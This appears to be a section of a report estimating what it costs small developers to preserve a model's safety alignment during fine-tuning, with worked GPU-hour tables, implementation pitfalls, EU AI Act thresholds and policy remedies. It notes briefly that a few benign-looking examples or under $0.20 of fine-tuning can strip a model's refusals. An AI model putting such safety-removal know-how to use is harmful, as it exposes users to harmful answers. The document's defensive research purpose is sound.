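Suppose a plain fine-tuning run takes 2 GPU-hours and a safety evaluation that includes over-refusal takes 0.5. The developer would have tried four learning rates anyway, which takes 8 GPU-hours. The developer is considering one method from each family: mixing in safety data, a KL penalty, and an EMA of the weights. Each method has one safety setting with three values worth trying.

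The slowdown factors are 1.1 for mixing, 4/3 for the KL penalty and 1.0 for EMA. The mixing factor assumes 10% more data, the share used in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. It also fits the overhead table above, where mixing took 9% longer per step than SafeDelta, which intervenes only at the end of training. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) reports a slowdown of only 2% for mixing. The KL penalty's factor is calculated by adding a reference forward pass to full fine-tuning. Preparing the safety data takes 0.2 GPU-hours, about as long as generating a GR-SAP dataset.

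An estimate of 0.5 GPU-hours for an evaluation is plausible but uncertain. *BarrierSteer* (2026) reports that, on a machine with two GPUs, a HarmBench test took 6 to 15 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30 to 54 minutes for Llama-2-7B, and an over-refusal test added up to 10 minutes.

By the cost formula, a full grid of four learning rates and three safety settings takes 12 runs. For mixing, the extra cost is

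12 × (1.1 × 2 + 0.5) + 0.2 − 8 = 24.6 GPU-hours

A staged search takes far fewer runs. The developer uses the four plain runs to pick the learning rate, then tries the three safety settings at that rate. A developer who uses a fixed recipe, a published setting they trust, needs only one further run and one evaluation.

| Extra GPU-hours | Data mixing | KL penalty | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe (1 run) | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
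| Learning rate first, then three values (3 runs) | 8.3 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Full grid (12 runs) | 24.6 | 30.0 | 22.0 |

Changing only the search can save about 90% of the compute, compared with at most 27% from changing only the method. A KL penalty with a staged search uses less than half as much compute as EMA with a full grid, even though EMA does not lengthen a run. A paper on the KL penalty would normally report only the slowdown of one run, which is 0.67 GPU-hours here, but the full grid uses 45 times that amount.

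One KL run with its evaluation takes 3.17 GPU-hours and one EMA run takes 2.5, so testing one more EMA value in the staged search would bring EMA's total to 10.0 GPU-hours, above KL's 9.5.

The staged KL search takes 15.8 GPU-hours if it also retries the two neighbouring learning rates with the chosen penalty strength, which is still about half of what the full grid takes. Entesari and Fazlyab also avoided a full grid when they chose three settings for their method. They varied one setting at a time around a central choice, which takes nine runs instead of the 40 in a full grid of the same values.

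Testing the four plain models for safety and choosing among them is cheaper than anything in the table, at four evaluations, or 2 GPU-hours.

### When the slowdown matters more

In this example, the number of runs matters more than the slowdown because the slowdowns are small and the developer has the resources for a search. Some methods are much slower. SaLoRA added 92% to the training time in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, and SafeGrad without a reference model nearly doubled the GB-hours in Yi and colleagues' measurements. Panacea made fine-tuning take 3.3 times as long in Tan and colleagues' timings. At that rate, one fixed-recipe run and its evaluation would take 7.2 GPU-hours in the example, almost as much as the whole staged search for EMA.

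Extra seeds multiply the runs for every method, so they widen the gaps between methods but barely change the ranking. The KL penalty uses 0.67 more GPU-hours per run than EMA. This difference adds up to 2 GPU-hours over the three runs of a staged search and 24 over a full grid with three seeds, which is more than any staged search uses in total.

The ranking can change if one method needs more seeds than another. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three small models on medical, legal and financial text, with three seeds for each setting. After plain fine-tuning on finance, Gemma-2 2B had an average ASR of 4.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds. With replayed preference data mixed in, the three seeds gave 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%. A developer who trained only the first would have thought the method worked.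 If mixing needs three seeds for each value and EMA needs one, the staged search takes 24.5 GPU-hours for mixing and 7.5 for EMA, and the slowdown of 1.1 explains little of the difference.

The slowdown matters less when evaluations use more compute. If an evaluation takes 10 GPU-hours, as a long test of an agent might, the staged searches take 36.8, 38.0 and 36.0 GPU-hours, so the three methods are nearly equal. Testing the four plain models then takes 40 GPU-hours and is no longer the option that uses the least compute. This ranking changes when an evaluation uses more compute than three plain runs, which take 6 GPU-hours here.

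Model size has the largest effect. Suppose a plain run takes 200 GPU-hours, an evaluation takes 5, and the developer can afford only one run with or without a safety method. The search disappears, and the extra cost is the slowdown plus one evaluation:

| One run only | Slowdown | Evaluation and data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixing | 20.0 | 5.2 | 25.2 |
| KL penalty | 66.7 | 5.0 | 71.7 |
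| EMA | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The single-run figure in a paper is now a good guide if the published setting works. The developer could check this by searching on a smaller model, though the best setting may not carry over to the larger one. Lee, Patil and colleagues chose a penalty strength of 30 for agents with 3 or 4 billion parameters and 300 for agents with 8 billion, although most of the strengths they tried gave similar results.

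With a very small model, fixed costs make up a larger share of the total. If a run and an evaluation take 0.1 GPU-hours each, the staged search takes 0.8 GPU-hours for mixing, 0.7 for the KL penalty and 0.6 for EMA. Mixing is now the most expensive because of the 0.2 GPU-hours spent on data, but all three cost about $2 or less at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

Engineering time usually determines which method is cheaper well before that point. In the staged search, the KL penalty uses exactly one plain run's worth of compute more than EMA, which is 2 GPU-hours or $5 in the main example. At $50 an hour, the lower of METR's two rates, $5 pays for six minutes of work. If EMA took an hour longer to set up, the KL penalty would be cheaper overall until a plain run reached 20 GPU-hours, or 60 at METR's higher rate of $150.

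### Engineering tasks in each family

The code for most of these methods is short, but checking that it does what the developer intended takes longer than writing it. Paramkusham's experiments document several mistakes that produced no error message. None of the three safety methods tested (replay, preference training and merging) lowered ASR in the two models that were safe to begin with.

The replay failed because its examples were the preferred answers from a well-known public preference dataset, and most of those are helpful answers, not refusals. Training Gemma-2 2B on such answers alone raised its ASR from 1.5% to 24.5%. An engineer using a data-based method therefore has to read a sample of the safety data to confirm that it contains refusals. The replay's failure was hard to detect from the task metrics, since held-out task loss hardly varied between seeds.

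The preference training (DPO) had no effect. Its loss stayed near 0.693, or ln 2, the value for a model that doesn't distinguish the better answer from the worse one. The reference model was also the wrong one. Training started from a model already adapted to its subject, but the reference was the model before adaptation, so the penalty worked against that adaptation. The same mistake is possible with any KL penalty. An engineer who adds one has to check which weights the reference uses, and log the penalty separately from the task loss to see whether it has any effect.

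Paramkusham's first version of merging, a form of repair after training, used a plausible but faulty shortcut. It combined the thin LoRA matrices of the task and safety adapters before multiplying them, which gave the safety change a quarter of its strength instead of half and added unwanted cross terms. Correcting the merge cut the average rise in ASR from 9.1 points to 1.3.

Tuning the learning rate or batch size gives an engineer few chances to make a mistake. With EMA, the engineer has to decide how to average the weights, which Kim and colleagues leave unclear, and then make sure that the tests and the release both use the averaged weights.

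Every family's results depend on the judge, and its errors can be larger than any difference between methods. Paramkusham's judge searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, but one of the models often wrote "I can't" with a curly one. The judge missed those refusals, so the model's measured ASR after legal training was 70.2% instead of 10.2%. Re-scoring the saved answers fixed the error without any new training, which is a good reason to save model answers.

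| | Data-based | Regularization-based | Optimizer-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Refusals, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | None for a plain weight penalty; safety data for EWC; safety prompts for a KL penalty aimed at refusals | None |
| Search | Source and share of safety data | Penalty strength, then the learning rate again | Learning rate and batch size, which the task may need anyway; averaging rate and interval for EMA |
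| Evaluation | ASR, with a large over-refusal test | ASR and task score at each strength | ASR for each setting that does well on the task, plus over-refusal for the chosen model |
| Memory | Almost none | A copy of the original weights, often avoidable with LoRA; also Fisher values for EWC | None for tuning; a copy of the trained weights for EMA |
| Engineering tasks | Read and balance the examples; write harmless test prompts that suit the business | Change the loss; check the reference model; log the penalty | None beyond scripts for tuning; for EMA, settle the procedure and release the averaged weights |

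## What the full cost means for small developers

In this section, a small developer is anyone without a safety team who fine-tunes a model that someone else aligned. A start-up might train an open 8-billion-parameter model to answer customers' questions, and a university group might train one to classify interview transcripts. A town council might want a chatbot that explains housing benefits in two languages, and a hobbyist might train a storytelling model on a gaming graphics card at home. These developers differ in money and skill, but most make only one or two models, so they can't spread one-time costs over many.

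### What a small project pays

Compute is the smallest part of the bill for a model of this size. An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Advertised prices tend to be higher. In mid-October, the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, while an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Amazon charged $5.97 an hour per H100 that month for prepaid eight-GPU machines (IntuitionLabs, *H100 Rental Prices Compared*, 2025, since updated).

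The table shows the cost of the earlier worked example at the 28 November price and at Amazon's price. In that example, a plain run took 2 GPU-hours and the developer mixed in safety data.

| Approach | Extra GPU-hours | At $2.95 | At $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test four models the developer made anyway | 2.0 | $6 | $12 |
| Fixed recipe | 2.9 | $9 | $17 |
| Staged search | 8.3 | $24 | $50 |
| Full grid | 24.6 | $73 | $147 |

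An engineer's eight-hour day costs $400 to $1,200 at the two rates METR paid, so even the full grid at Amazon's price costs less than half a day of work.

Fine-tuning services are cheap too. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, has charged $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3-8B since July 2026, according to Huynh's *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026). Huynh estimates that, for small models, this is two to four times the price of renting a GPU directly. Costbench's *Lamini vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing* lists the prices of a competitor, Together AI, as $0.48 for LoRA and $0.54 for full fine-tuning. Customers pay for every epoch and every pass over their validation data, according to Together AI's *Pricing*. Training with LoRA on a million tokens for three epochs would therefore cost $1.44, and 12 such runs would cost about $17.

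The fixed costs are much larger than the costs for each model. Suppose a developer spends two days choosing safety data, writing test prompts that suit the business and connecting the scripts. At $100 an hour, midway between METR's rates, that work costs $1,600. Each model then needs a staged search, which costs $24, and two hours of reading answers, which costs $200.

| Models sharing the setup | Setup per model | Search and reading per model | Total per model |
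|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,600 | $224 | $1,824 |
| 10 | $160 | $224 | $384 |
| 100 | $16 | $224 | $240 |

The start-up with one model pays over seven times as much per model as a company with 100. Its four ordinary training runs cost $24, and protecting the model costs about 77 times as much. This estimate assumes two days of work, which a coding agent might reduce to a couple of hours. The total for one model would then be $424, still mostly for people's time.

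Whether $1,824 is a lot depends on the project's other costs. Costbench estimates that preparing the training data takes $3,000 to $8,000 of labour, and that hosting the finished model costs $4,700 a month. The hosting figure may be high, since one H100 at $2.95 an hour costs about $2,150 a month. Even so, a start-up that pays for hosting all year could probably afford to preserve its model's alignment. For a hobbyist who runs the model at home, the same work could cost more than the rest of the project.

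Some small developers also face limits that money doesn't remove. Stanford has no institutional agreement with Together AI or Tinker, and Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) warns researchers that the university hasn't approved either service for its data. A group with sensitive interviews has to train on machines it controls, which takes more setup. The town council needs people who can judge answers in both languages. GPUs can also be hard to rent, especially for someone who needs one card for an afternoon and can't reasonably commit to a one-year contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity sold out in early 2026, while the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March.

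Compute cost becomes an obstacle with larger models. If a plain fine-tuning run takes 200 GPU-hours and a safety evaluation takes 5, a staged search with mixed-in safety data adds about 675 GPU-hours, or $2,000, and a full grid search adds $5,600. Evaluating an agent can also cost hundreds of dollars per model.

### Why a small developer might do nothing

Three start-ups could release equally unsafe models for different reasons. One assumes that fine-tuning left the original safety training intact. Another has seen the attack success rate (ASR) rise, but its only engineer has no time to fix the model. The third knows about the problem and could pay to fix it, but expects to lose nothing if the model misbehaves.

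Free GPU time would do little to help any of them. The start-up that doesn't know about the problem needs to see a safety score, preferably without asking for one. The busy engineer needs settings and data that already work. The indifferent start-up needs a reason to act, such as a customer's refusal to buy an untested model.

It is uncertain how common each case is. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers don't know that fine-tuning can weaken safety, and Stanford HAI warned in 2024 that customers of commercial services could weaken it unintentionally. Both are informed judgements rather than measurements of how many developers are unaware.

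Lee and colleagues found that specialists publishing comparisons of LoRA variants often skip the hyperparameter search. Hobbyists probably do too, though this evidence is indirect and hobbyists have less reason to compare methods.

Model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, could provide better evidence. Researchers could draw a random sample of fine-tuned models from a public repository, record which cards give a safety score from before and after fine-tuning, and run the same safety test on every model. Interviews with the developers of the unsafe models would help show whether they didn't know about the problem or lacked the time to address it. Researchers could also run the main training libraries' example scripts unchanged, as many beginners do, and test how safe the resulting models are.

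### Whether hidden costs deter adoption

The argument that hidden costs keep small developers from protecting their models has four premises:

1. Protecting a model costs more than papers report.
2. The developer has to pay most of that cost.
3. The developer knows roughly what the cost will be before deciding.
4. The cost is greater than what the developer expects to gain from a safer model.

The first premise is well supported when the cost is expressed as a ratio. In the worked example, a full search with a KL penalty took 45 times the slowdown that a paper would normally report. But the search is cheap in dollars for a small model, so the argument depends on engineers' time.

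The second premise usually holds for someone who downloads an open model. It holds less well when the provider has already trained the model to resist damage from fine-tuning, or when a fine-tuning service runs the safety tests.

The third premise is the weakest. A developer who reads that a method adds 15% to training time, but not about the search for good settings, has more reason to try it. The hidden cost appears later, when the published settings fail on a new model. The developer may then give up, or release a model with a badly tuned penalty and believe it is safe. Developers who don't know that fine-tuning can reduce safety never compare costs. Hidden costs probably cause more failed attempts than refusals to try, though they can still deter people who have heard from colleagues that these methods are hard to get working.

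The fourth premise depends on the consequences of an unsafe answer. Suppose protection lowers the chance of a serious incident by one percentage point. If an incident would cost the developer $50,000, protection is worth $500, which justifies paying for the $424 version but not the $1,824 version. At $500,000 per incident, protection is worth $5,000, which justifies either version. A hobbyist who expects to lose nothing wouldn't pay even $9 for a fixed recipe. Cutting the cost therefore mainly changes decisions for developers who would lose a moderate amount in an incident.

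### Whether LoRA, a low learning rate and a test are enough

One reply to the deterrence argument is that small developers don't need a retention method. They can use LoRA with a low learning rate, run a standard safety test and release the model if it passes. This costs almost nothing extra and is probably good advice for many models. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' LoRA experiments, average harmfulness rose for only one of four models.

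But neither setting reliably protects a model, as shown by Alssum and colleagues' LoRA runs on mathematics and Zhang and colleagues' results for Mistral at a low learning rate. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks and defences on the same models and hardware. They found that a defence's effectiveness depends on the model's architecture and how well the model was aligned beforehand, so a recipe that protects one model may fail on another.

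The test is the most valuable part of this advice because it shows whether the cheap settings were enough. It has to cover the languages and risks that matter to the business, since a standard English test could miss harmful answers in Korean or discriminatory reasons given by a loan model. If the model fails, the developer needs one of the retention methods and has to consider the cost of a search again.

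### Whether liability and customers matter more

Another reply is that developers respond to consequences more than to costs. A case in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) gives this view some support. Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds AI agents for banks and insurers, got a law firm's opinion on its position under the Act and regularly benchmarks its system. It also assessed its own compliance in June 2024, more than a year before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

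Unique AI sells to banks, which are unusually demanding customers, and it doesn't alter the underlying language models, so its case isn't direct evidence about retention methods. It does suggest that a growing company will pay for checks when its market and the law give it a reason to. Other customers could create a similar reason. For example, a council buying a chatbot could ask for its attack success rate and over-refusal rate before and after fine-tuning, and the supplier could run both tests for a few dollars plus the time to read the answers.

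Cost still matters once a developer has a reason to act. A supplier that wants to satisfy the council at the lowest price may run only a small English test. An inexpensive, thorough and widely recognized test would make it easier for the council to ask for more testing.

### Cheaper computing and the safety tax

Governments could also subsidize computing, but this might not improve safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competitors who are developing a potentially dangerous technology and choosing how much to spend on making it safer. When the competitors are alike, a higher price for computing improves safety if and only if performance scales faster than safety. One explanation is that expensive computing makes everyone buy less of it, and if performance then falls by more than safety, the technology becomes less dangerous overall.

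The results on subsidies are also mixed. A large enough subsidy to a single competitor can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily low. Subsidizing a competitor who is much more safety-conscious than the others typically reduces the risk too, but subsidizing one who is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it. When competitors differ in productivity, supporting the more productive one is often better.

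The model describes a race to build a dangerous technology, so it fits a council making a benefits chatbot poorly. The results are more relevant to start-ups competing to sell similar products. A start-up that receives free GPU time can use it for safety tests, but it can also train a larger model or train for longer, and more aggressive training may weaken safety further. A subsidy that pays only for safety tests or safety data avoids this problem, unless the start-up cuts its own safety budget in response.

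For the smallest projects, a rise or fall in the price of computing barely changes the total cost. In the setup example, doubling the GPU price raises the cost of protecting a single model by only 1.3%. The increase is 10% for a company with 100 models, because it spends much less on setup per model.

### What EU law requires of someone who fine-tunes

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). As a rough test, the modification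 must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

If modifiers don't know that figure and can't estimate it, they use a third of a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. This rule still seems to apply. The European Commission repeats it in its FAQ, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), which summarizes the July 2026 amendments to the Act, lists no change to it.

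Small developers are far below the threshold of a third of 10²³ operations. Full fine-tuning takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on 3 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold is about 230,000 times that. An H100 running at an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 23,000 hours to reach it, at a cost of $68,000.

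A modifier who did cross that threshold would have fairly light duties, covering only the modification. They would mainly have to document the changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. They would have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks only if it has systemic risk. Using a third of 10²⁵ operations would cost nearly $7 million on the same assumptions.

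The threshold measures compute, which is a poor guide to how much safety a modification removes. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20. Endal and colleagues similarly object that the threshold may miss changes that use little compute but greatly alter a model's risks. They also point out that the threshold is only indicative, so a modification below it could in principle still count as significant. Small developers probably don't have to worry about this. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

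Other parts of the Act can still apply to a small developer's product. According to Mayer Brown, since 2 August 2026 new chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment start on 2 December 2027. A start-up with a customer-support bot must tell users that the bot is an AI, but the rules for modified models don't require the start-up to show that the bot still refuses harmful requests. If it sells the same model to rank job applicants, it will need risk management, logs and human oversight. Endal and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue. The Commission's guidelines don't cover liability law, so a developer with no duties as a model provider may still have to pay for harm.

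Providers normally have to tell businesses that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations, but providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. A small developer who adapts an open model may therefore have no right to information about its safety training, and will have to measure the safety of both the original model and the fine-tuned version.

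### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Whom it helps most | Who would pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested default recipes | People who don't know about the problem or have no time for a search | Model providers or maintainers of training libraries | The settings may not suit another model or task |
| Shared safety data and tests | People with little time | Public funders, universities or model providers | Poor data can make a model less safe |
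| Checks by fine-tuning services | People who don't know about the problem | The service, or its customers through the price | They miss people who train on their own machines |
| Reporting of tuning budgets | People choosing between methods | Researchers | Many small developers never read the papers |

A default fine-tuning recipe can help developers who don't know that fine-tuning can weaken alignment. Learning-rate warm-up is a good candidate because it adds no compute and gave most of the protection in one of Qi, Panda and colleagues' tests on harmless data. Model providers could publish tested settings with each new model, and library maintainers could make them the default.

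Developing a recipe costs little per user if enough people use it. In the worked example, trying all 12 combinations for data mixing on five tasks, with three seeds each, would take about 490 GPU-hours and cost $1,430. Using the recipe instead of a staged search saves each user 5.4 GPU-hours, or $16, so the savings cover the computing cost after about 90 users. If the recipe also saves each user an hour of work at $50, that number falls to about 22. The recipe should include a safety test, because some users will have a model or task that the recipe doesn't suit.

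Shared safety data saves even more time, but whoever publishes it has to test it by training several models, to avoid repeating the problem with BeaverTails. Shared test prompts also need a private portion, since a developer or a coding agent could train on the public ones. The council might benefit most from a good shared set of prompts in its second language, which it would struggle to write and check alone.

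A fine-tuning service is well placed to run checks because it already has the original model to compare with the fine-tuned one. At $2.95 an hour, a test with 1,840 harmful prompts costs about 31 cents. That would add about a fifth to the price of a $1.44 job, but about 2% to a job ten times larger. The service should test the finished model instead of relying on a scan of the customer's data because, as Stanford HAI explains, 10 to 100 examples that moderation tools don't flag can be enough to remove a model's refusals. It should also report over-refusal, since reporting only the attack success rate could push customers towards models that refuse too much.

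Reporting tuning budgets takes researchers little effort, because they can take the number of runs, the ranges searched and the GPU-hours from their logs. Few hobbyists will read these figures, but the people who write default recipes will, and they could use them to pick methods that work after two or three tuning runs rather than fifty.
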